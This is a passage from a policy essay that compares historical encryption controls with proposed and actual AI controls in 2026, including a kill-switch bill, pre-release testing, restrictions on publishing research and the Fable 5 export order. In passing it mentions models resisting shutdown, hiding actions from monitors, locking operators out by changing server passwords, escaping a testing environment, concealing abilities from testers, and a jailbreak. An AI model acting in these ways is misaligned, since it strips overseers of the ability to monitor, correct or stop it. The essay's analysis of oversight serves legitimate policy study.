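In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a different kind of switch. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It would apply only to companies that offer models as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from them, and only to models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop.

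The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident", which includes a model interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing $100 million of damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department refused or did not reply within five days, the company could go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

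The duty requires little that is new. Anthropic switched off two models in one night in June 2026, and any company that runs its own servers can do something similar. The first objection has little force here because the operator already has the necessary access. Complexity is also less of a problem than it was for escrow, because a single department would give orders to a handful of companies it knew well, whereas under escrow thousands of police forces would have sent urgent requests.

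The greater danger is in using the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a summary of an article by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that a kill switch would create new risks for essential infrastructure. A hospital or power company that relied on a model could suffer badly if the model were shut down. The bill partly addresses this by directing officials to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Its critics also imagine a model that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its operators out. A switch that depended on those passwords would be useless, but a better design could avoid this problem, perhaps by letting staff cut the power.

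The bill has two larger gaps. Its definitions largely leave out open weights, which no company can switch off, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment days before the bill's launch. It is unclear whether officials could have used the emergency power in that case, because the incident began during a test but continued outside the testing environment.

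Foreign customers might reasonably worry about an off switch that the US government could order a company to use. They already have that worry, because the June 2026 export order had the same effect without a law requiring such a switch.

### Testing and approval before release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three further proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

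| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval required before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

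Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin.

Testing doesn't change the model, so it creates no new way for an attacker to get in. That makes it the mandate least like Clipper, although an approval scheme can lead a developer to add cruder safeguards to pass. The objection to a central store applies if the regulator takes copies of unreleased weights or keeps detailed notes on what each model can do. Placing evaluators inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, avoids extra copies but gives more people access to the original, and Abelson and colleagues warned in 1997 that insiders with legitimate access are hard to guard against.

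Tests can miss an ability because a model may hide it, or because a user may later find a way to bring it out that the testers didn't try. If the model is closed, officials can correct the mistake by ordering the company to withdraw it. They can't recall open weights once they are released, so testers would need to examine altered copies beforehand too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A ban on publishing the weights would also have to survive the free-speech arguments against prior restraint.

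As with key escrow, the main weakness of mandatory testing for AI models is that people can switch to foreign substitutes, unless China tests its own models too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks China might agree to at least some testing, because a pandemic that started with an AI-designed virus would harm it as well. Nobody could have made that argument for escrow, because the Chinese government had nothing to gain from the FBI being able to listen to Americans' calls.

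### Whether the mandate or the user was the problem

Clipper is an odd example of a failed mandate, because nobody had to use it. NIST stressed in 1994 that the chip was voluntary for the private sector. Officials promoted it by buying it for government use and promising easier exports, while continuing to restrict exports of competing products. If compulsion had been the only problem, a voluntary chip should have found some customers.

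Key escrow found very few buyers because they had to pay for a feature that served the government. Companies accepted much the same mechanism when it met their own needs. Abelson and colleagues explain that businesses sometimes want spare keys to stored data, in case an employee leaves and nobody can open the files, and that they need to keep those keys on their own premises under their own rules. Hardly anyone needs to recover the key to a finished telephone call, the key the government wanted most.

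A mandate can last even when it works against the user. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. The law is still in force, though it gave the targets of wiretaps no benefit. According to the 2015 report, it covered only regulated telephone systems, and state-backed hackers have sometimes exploited the weaknesses it required. It lasted because there were few telephone companies, regulators knew who they were, and most callers had no other network to use. Encryption users, by contrast, could leave an escrow system by installing free software.

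Refusals in open-weight models face the same problem as Clipper. The people they are meant to stop want to remove them and have the model file on their own computers. Location checks also work against the person holding the chip, but an H100, unlike a model, can't be downloaded. An honest data centre loses little by proving where its equipment is, and might gain if the proof made export licences easier to obtain. Huizenga's amendment asks Commerce to consider easing licences in this way.

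The duties on AI companies resemble the wiretapping law more than Clipper, since they would fall on a few large firms that regulators can find and fine. One supporter, Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that developers who can stop their systems will win customers from those who can't. If he is right, most companies would build in the ability to shut down their models without a law. They would have less reason to welcome the emergency order, because they would lose income while the model was off, and their customers could move to an open-weight model that no American official could shut down.

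## Restricting publication of research in cryptography and in AI

A government can also limit what researchers publish, before there is a product to license or switch off. The NSA tried this with cryptography in the late 1970s, more than a decade before PGP, and ended up with a voluntary scheme under which it objected to very few papers. Some people now want stricter limits on AI research. In December 2026 the NSA was reportedly considering new rules for cryptography research at AI companies.

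### From a warning letter to voluntary review

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned a symposium that included several papers on new encryption methods. Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to warn the IEEE that presenting them could violate the Arms Export Control Act. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

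Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, had already asked NSA staff which subjects he should avoid, but they would not tell him. A university lawyer advised him that publishing the work would not in itself break federal law, and the symposium went ahead. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would have to defend them if the government prosecuted, which it never did.

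In 1978, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented, six months after his university applied for a patent on it. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described its principles to anyone except federal agents. The office gave no reason or end date and mentioned no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders within the year.

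The NSA also tried to influence research by intervening in how it was funded. In the summer of 1980 it reviewed grant proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ron Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, had sent to the National Science Foundation. Inman told the foundation that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and offered to discuss having the NSA fund the work instead. The foundation funded both men anyway, but Adleman had to show it any result that might need classification and wait up to 60 days before publishing. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the same condition and negotiated a different one. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts.

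Inman had called publicly for legal limits on publication in January 1979. He argued that if American academics published freely, foreign governments would learn to protect their messages better and might find weaknesses in American codes. His legal position was weak because Justice Department lawyers had advised the White House in 1978 that using export rules to license cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

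The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's own general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the agency really needed. The scheme they proposed instead, which Denning (1981), in *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*, brought to computer scientists, worked like this:

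1. The NSA said which subjects it wanted to see, after consulting the professional societies.
2. An author who chose to take part sent the manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA returned it promptly, explaining any changes or delay it wanted as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
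5. The author and the journal could still ignore the result.

Davida, a member of the group, voted against it. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge of working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two. Wallerstein writes that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended, but doesn't say what the authors changed. The NSA was less happy with the scheme as a whole, because it saw papers only when the journals did and worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through.

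The scheme suited a field in which a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, published fewer than 100 papers a year. It faded as cryptography grew and more of the work came from companies and other countries. By 1989 it was too weak to keep a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, from getting out. Xerox sent the paper to the NSA and, after the agency objected, agreed not to publish it. But one of the paper's outside readers gave a copy to John Gilmore, who posted it on the Internet. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the next year.

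### Why training methods resemble ciphers

A training method is the part of an AI system most like an encryption algorithm, because it is usually short enough to remember and other people can rediscover it.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. The company said it had used reinforcement learning but kept the details secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model of similar ability, R1, together with the method. DeepSeek had its model attempt each problem several times and scored every answer. It then calculated

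A = (r − m) ÷ s

where r is an answer's score, m is the average score for that problem and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of eight are right and score 1, while the others score 0, then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. With this kind of training and no worked examples to copy, an early version of R1 went from solving 16 per cent of the problems on a hard mathematics competition to 71 per cent.

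Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI's secrecy had contained those ideas for four months, compared with four years for GCHQ's secrecy about its own version of RSA.

Unlike RSA, DeepSeek's formula is useful only to someone who already has a strong model. DeepSeek started from V3, which has 671 billion weights. When it applied similar training to a model with 32 billion, that model scored only 47 per cent on the same competition.

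Finding out what works takes expensive experiments, so the most valuable secret may be which of fifty plausible ideas still helps in a very large model. A government or company could keep that secret for longer than it could keep a formula secret.

Secrecy also harms an AI company less than it harms a cryptographer. Users have little reason to trust a cipher until outsiders have tried to break it, whereas a company can measure for itself whether a training method works. The company's secrets leak mainly through employees who move to rivals. They can't take the weights, but they can remember which experiments failed, and California generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

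### Proposals to restrict AI research

Mark and Scher examine a scheme that would let federal agencies classify AI research, including research by private companies and universities. Publishing the classified results would carry the same penalties as publishing other classified information. The scheme follows the Atomic Energy Act, which governs nuclear secrets. Mark and Scher want to keep dangerous methods from criminals and rival states, and they consider the legal test for a prior restraint the biggest obstacle.

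The best historical example for supporters of secrecy is a voluntary one. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantities. This applies better to the results of large AI experiments than to a formula such as DeepSeek's, because a rival has to repeat the experiment and may make a mistake.

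Mark and Scher also suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped keep the bomb from terrorists. That is possible, but uranium and plutonium are extremely hard to produce, and they themselves point out that the basic science was public before the war. Chips are a similar but weaker barrier for AI, because they are on general sale in most countries.

Some draft treaties go further. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research into more efficient training. Without the research restriction, better methods would soon let a legal run produce a model that once needed far more than 10²⁴ operations. The reasoning is sound, but the restriction would be very hard to enforce, because two people can do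 such research with a whiteboard, and inspectors can't detect that as they could a building that uses 40 megawatts.

Companies can also withhold research when no law requires it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and published a paper describing it. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce convincing fake text. It released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two graduates of Brown University released a replica of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

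The delay gave researchers nine months to study the risks, but it could not have restricted access to GPT-2 for much longer. OpenAI had withheld the weights but published the method, and at that price other people could train the weights themselves.

Leading American companies now sell access to their models at once and keep the methods secret, which is more or less the opposite of what OpenAI did in 2019. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. By 2025 Google DeepMind was reportedly delaying some papers by six months. The companies still publish a good deal of safety research and long accounts of their safety tests.

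DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have published much more about how they train their models than American companies, which already keep their best methods to themselves. A US classification law would therefore restrict American universities most, since Chinese companies could continue publishing.

### Nuclear secrecy and the 1985 directive

The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. People call such information "born secret". The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) covered this rule, public cryptography and secret patents in a single report.

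The rule had its main test in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist, had pieced together from public sources and interviews how a hydrogen bomb works, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article. In March a federal judge temporarily barred publication. He thought that wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only delay an article. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped the case before any appeals court had ruled on the law, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

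The order delayed the article by about six months and probably made it famous. No new country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article, which fits the view that materials and engineering matter more than the idea. The born-secret rule is narrower than any likely rule for AI. Few people outside the weapons business need to know how to set off a hydrogen bomb, but the same training method can improve both a program that writes malicious code and one that reads medical scans.

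The Reagan administration took a different approach to most science, directing in September 1985 (NSDD-189) that the products of basic research stay unrestricted as far as possible. The government was supposed to restrict federally funded university research only when national security required it, and only by classifying it.

This gives AI research only limited protection. The directive distinguishes fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish, from proprietary research, which companies keep secret for commercial or security reasons. Much of the work at Anthropic or OpenAI is proprietary, and the government doesn't fund it. The directive also exempts restrictions in existing statutes, including export law. Officials had applied export rules even to papers at open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might be in the audience, according to the National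 Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The State Department could therefore refuse Daniel Bernstein permission to publish his paper in the 1990s.

### AI-found weaknesses in 2026

In 2026 AI companies began finding weaknesses in cryptography faster than academics were used to. They published some of the results and withheld others, which allows a comparison of two kinds of voluntary review.

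The first results came out in July. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of AES, the cipher that protects most stored data. Anthropic reported that the model had worked mostly on its own and that neither attack affected any system in use. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their method from the competition to become a US standard, according to The Hacker News (2026). HAWK had not yet been deployed, so no systems had to be replaced.

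The next results concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to resist future quantum computers. On 16 November Anthropic showed its findings to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts, and on 30 November it published four papers. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day.

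One paper described a quantum attack in which the number of operations grows roughly like n raised to the power log n, where n measures the size of the lattice. Leaving out all the constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise that number from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while an attack needing 2ⁿ operations would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². This is a serious theoretical advance, but the constants are enormous, and the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength in another way. The panel estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards with this attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. It expected the attack to improve and advised people to keep moving to the new standards. The other three papers supported the security of lattice systems.

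This review took two weeks and ended in publication, which the panel had no power to prevent. During those two weeks, people falsely claimed on social media that someone had broken RSA (Martin 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Publication let other experts check the claims against the mathematics.

Officials were more worried about a separate set of unpublished discoveries. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed findings that affected some cryptography in current use but did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had consulted the government about what to disclose and when, and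 were withholding their methods. Neither they nor the government named the affected ciphers.

| | 1981 scheme | Lattice papers | Unpublished discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed the work before publication | The NSA, alongside the journal | Independent cryptographers | The NSA and other officials |
| Could the author publish anyway? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Route of appeal | A committee of five | None needed | None announced |
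| Result | Concerns about 2 of about 46 papers by 1982 | Full publication after two weeks | A warning to switch ciphers, without the details |

The government seems to have asked for more than a say over disclosure. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to pause work on the mathematics that might unlock encryption, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. If so, the pause did not cover finished results, because Anthropic published the lattice papers during it. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports of a request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

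Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering formal rules that would require security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work at AI companies, make it harder for commercial users to use AI to search for weaknesses, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. The first look would resolve the agency's old complaint that it saw papers no earlier than the journals did. The compulsory review that Davida feared did not come about in the 1980s, but these rules would come much closer to it.

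Goldwasser (2026), a prominent cryptographer at MIT, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. The companies cite her view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. HAWK is a good example of her point. A cipher that already protects millions of websites is a harder case, because publishing an attack helps criminals until the websites' owners have replaced the cipher. That justifies delaying publication of the attack but not halting the research, since defenders need to know which ciphers to replace.

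The delay also can't last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and they point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, makes the objection in a headline, "No way to maintain a monopoly over math". A year's monopoly might be enough for an attack on a cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, although many other organisations will take longer.

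Secrecy has already made that move harder to plan. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who know the details have promised to keep quiet, so everyone else has to guess from hints and rumours which ciphers are affected. He expects a rushed and expensive upgrade that could bring down important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and was using them. Nobody outside the agency can answer that, which is a good reason not to let an organisation that reads other people's messages decide whether to disclose weaknesses. In this case, however, the NSA did tell people to switch.

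Voluntary review worked in both 1981 and 2026 partly because few people had anything to submit and the NSA had the expertise to judge it. The "blockbuster" results the NSA had feared came from companies that reported them without a legal order. AI research in general lacks both the small number of submissions and the expert reviewer. NeurIPS, one of several large AI conferences, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025, and no agency could say which of them would matter in a model a thousand times larger. Reviewers can also safely release a secret about a broken cipher once people have replaced the cipher, but they would have no obvious point at which to release a better training method.

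## What controls cost those who obey them

A control burdens the people who obey it even if it fails to keep the technology from anyone else. In the 1990s, the encryption rules cost American software companies foreign sales and left their customers with weaker security. For AI, the closest case so far is the June 2026 order on Anthropic's two best models, which lasted less than three weeks.

### Export-grade encryption

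Estimates of the lost sales differed widely. The National Academies' 1996 report on cryptography gave a few hundred million dollars a year as a plausible minimum. Two years later the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, put the cost to the American economy at $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. That figure included slower growth in businesses that relied on encryption and knock-on effects elsewhere, so it depended on guesses about how fast Internet trade would grow. Customers rarely bought encryption by itself. They usually bought it as part of a product such as an email system or a web server, so a company whose keys were too short could lose the whole contract.

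Online shopping made the problem more urgent, because buyers had to send card numbers across a network that strangers could tap. Americans could download Netscape's 128-bit browser if they confirmed where they lived, but many didn't bother and used the 40-bit export version. From 1997 the Commerce Department let Netscape and Microsoft export browsers that switched to 128 bits when they connected to an approved bank, but an ordinary foreign bookshop still had to use the weak 40-bit version.

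The rules also embarrassed allies. The export edition of Lotus Notes, an office email system, used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, which left the agency only 40 to guess. Lotus had announced this, but many of the Swedish officials and members of parliament who used the software learned of it only in 1997.

Some software still supported the weakened encryption fifteen years after the rules ended. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker force many browsers and websites to use the old 512-bit RSA export keys, which cost about $100 to break. Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing keys, was announced that May and affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites.

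### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after it went on sale, so few customers can have depended on it heavily. *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept running. Even so, Woodward and Rogoyski describe some businesses stopping in the middle of tasks. Customers who bought the model through a large cloud platform lost it too, because the order bound Anthropic and every platform lost access at once. The best-documented case is Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a British MP, Al Carns, who said hospitals had lost Fable 5, but the article names no hospitals.

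Allied governments found they had little influence. Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. At the G7 summit in France the following week, President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in advanced models, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He also warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, though a similar order could cut off OpenAI's models too.

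Security teams had a stronger complaint than most customers. Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to the earlier Mythos Preview to look for flaws, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The Next Web lists NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the bodies that lost access. ENISA's inclusion is doubtful, because the same article reports that it was still negotiating for access a few days earlier.

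Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, argues in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the order took tools from the people who most needed them. He writes that Mythos Preview had found 271 bugs that the Firefox team fixed in a single release, and that more than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless. But he also notes that by late May open-source projects had repaired only 97, or about 6 per cent, of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. With so many known flaws still unrepaired, two or three weeks without new discoveries probably did limited damage. Krikorian says defenders were short of people to sort and repair flaws, and a model can help with that work too, so the shutdown still did them some harm.

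Anthropic's own losses are hard to pick out of its accounts. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue for the first half of 2026 was fourteen times the figure for a year earlier. Customers regained Fable 5 on the first day of the third quarter, and revenue for that quarter was $17 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a slowdown, but no company could have kept up the earlier pace for long. Investors still had a new risk to consider, because the company's prospectus lists lost revenue, disruption and harm to its reputation among the possible results of government action, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

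### Whether customers moved to foreign models

Graylin and Rosenwasser regard three releases as the market's response to the order. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out the day after the order, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The third was Fugu Ultra, which the Japanese company Sakana advertised as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

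At least Z.ai and Sakana were advertising in response to the order. Z.ai's announcement alluded to models that "can suddenly become unavailable", and the company's shares rose more than 30 per cent the next Monday, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Because a large model can't be trained overnight, Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 almost ready before the order. Z.ai or Rio might have brought a release forward by a few days, but Graylin and Rosenwasser give no evidence that either did.

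The usage figures have a similar timing problem. Chinese open-weight models made up about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, but their share had been rising since late 2024, and they had overtaken American models there before the order could have had much effect. Anthropic withdrew its models on a Friday evening, and Gordon reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter that week all came from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi.

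Price explains much of their popularity. A million tokens (fragments of text) from DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48, against $50 from Fable 5. OpenRouter's figures count tokens, so they make cheap models look more important than they would in a count of money. Suppose Chinese models had 61 per cent of the traffic at DeepSeek's price, and American models had the rest at Fable 5's. The Chinese models would then receive only about 10 per cent of the spending. (Most American models cost less than Fable 5, so the real share would be higher.)

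OpenRouter also attracts software developers who like to compare models and switch between them. Its data leave out people using the ChatGPT or Claude apps, and companies that buy directly from an AI developer or through a large cloud provider. Those companies find it harder to switch suppliers, and losing them would hurt American AI developers most.

CEPA, a think tank, says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. Some surely are, but they may not switch. European cloud services can cost up to 40 per cent more, according to a Capgemini executive quoted by Euronext. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) cites a survey in which 43 per cent of organisations said cost and performance outweighed concerns about national control. The survey came from a cloud computing company with no obvious reason to play those concerns down. A better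 test of CEPA's claim would compare what customers in allied countries spent on American models before and after June.

### The comparison with GPS

If the order damaged trust, the effect may show years later in what other countries build. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with GPS. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. They argue that the mere possibility of denial led Europe to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive its own system, GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

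GLONASS is the weakest of the three examples, because the Soviet Union began it in the 1970s as a military system. Galileo is the most relevant, because Europe built it despite decades of alliance with the United States. The June order arguably gave allies a stronger reason to act than GPS did, because the United States actually cut them off.

There is also some evidence that restricting exports encourages foreign firms to develop substitutes. Stout cites research on a 2007 American rule that restricted certain exports to China. Imports of the restricted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies.

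A leading AI model is much harder to duplicate than a navigation system, though. Galileo cost the European Union somewhat more than €10 billion over about two decades. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A navigation satellite lasts more than ten years, and knowing one's position to within a metre will be just as useful at the end of that time. A model that matches the leading ones falls behind within months, so a country would have to keep paying to keep up.

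The table gives Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates of what it would cost a country to depend less on American models. The two largest figures come partly from a consultancy's website.

| What the country buys | Approximate cost | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model adapted to its languages | Under $10 million | A useful model, based on someone else's work |
| Data centres to run open-weight models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A fallback that no foreign supplier can withdraw |
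| A cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3 billion to $5 billion | The hardware for large training runs, until better chips arrive |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | Nearly $40 billion | A site on the scale that leading developers are building |

Britain can afford the first two and is still far from the rest. Isambard-AI, its main public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The European Commission has larger plans, targeting €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and software over a decade. It announced them on 3 June, nine days before the order, and had not settled how to pay for them.

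The GPS comparison is therefore a better guide to whether countries will want an alternative than to what form it will take. Most countries will probably not train a rival to Fable 5, but they can keep a copy of a Chinese open-weight model and enough chips to run it. Europe could not have copied GPS in this way. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which would cost about $2.6 million at perhaps $40,000 each.

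This fallback has limits. Froman points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that such models are slightly behind the best and carry risks of their own. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing later versions. The chips used to run the models would usually be American, but chips already in a British data centre would keep working after an export ban unless their maker had built in a remote shut-off.

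### Two versions of one model

Anthropic already limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations and sold the public the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5, but after 26 June officials chose which organisations got Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press describes the result as a de facto licensing regime, with some models open to the public, some limited to approved users and some banned. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that could extend approved access to foreign countries or companies.

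This looks much like the 1997 exception for banks, when large institutions with official approval got strong encryption and smaller businesses did not. But the weaker version does a different kind of harm, because a 40-bit browser exposed its user's messages to thieves, whereas Fable 5's safeguards make it refuse some requests. Those refusals hurt people such as a hospital's security contractor, who may need to test an attack but is not on the approved list.

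A company can also change a hosted model for everyone at once, so a weakened version of Fable 5 is unlikely to still cause trouble years later. Customers had Fable 5 back on 1 July, a day after Commerce withdrew the controls, without installing anything. Export-grade encryption was in software on millions of separate machines, which is why the FREAK attack still worked in 2015.

Foreign customers can take less comfort in officials' ability to lift a restriction in a day, because officials can reimpose it just as quickly. A French company with a 40-bit browser in 1996 could at least count on keeping it. A company that needs a system to run for ten years may be safer with a weaker model on its own machines.

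Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that businesses may have to control every internal tool or automated agent that sends requests to a restricted model, including those that foreign employees use indirectly. Companies may leave the checks they add to comply in place after the restriction is lifted, as website owners did with the export ciphers.

### The case for a short interruption

Critics of the order accept part of the government's reasoning. Krikorian concedes that a control can gain time, and Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model like Mythos could help a hostile actor attack banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Officials may have feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Tech Policy Press notes that this account comes from a single source.

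The argument for caution is that cutting off access unnecessarily would do less lasting harm than waiting too long. If the jailbreak turned out to be minor, the government could restore access within weeks, as it did. If it was serious and officials waited, attackers might steal data or copy abilities, and no later order could undo that. Fable 5 was also very new, so withdrawing it later would have been more disruptive.

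Whether the order was worth its cost depends on how much danger it removed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the interruption cost everyone $500 million in total and that the attack officials feared would have cost $10 billion. The order would then have been worthwhile only if it cut the chance of the attack by more than five percentage points. A reduction that large would be hard to achieve if attackers had other tools. In British government tests that Krikorian cites, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Mythos 5, a later model, may have had a larger lead over GPT-5.5.

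Even if officials had good reason for caution, that doesn't explain why the order covered everyone. Anthropic had already vetted the institutions that used Mythos Preview, so officials could have exempted many of them on 12 June instead of making approved defenders wait two weeks. Exempting close allies would have done little harm to security and might have avoided much of the damage to trust. Macron said at the summit that France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation with the United States broke down.

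## Whether greater potential for harm justifies stronger controls

An order such as the one on Fable 5 is worth its cost only if it prevents enough harm. People who favour controls on AI think the harm at stake is much greater than anything encryption made possible. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Encryption mainly hides what people do, while a capable AI model can help them do it.
2. The worst outcomes of misusing AI are far larger than the worst outcomes of misusing encryption.
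3. The larger the possible harm, the easier it is to justify a control that stops only some attackers.
4. So controls on AI can be defensible where similar controls on encryption were not.

If this argument is sound, it could justify AI controls even if they worked no better than the encryption controls did and had many of the same leaks.

### Hiding a crime and helping to commit one

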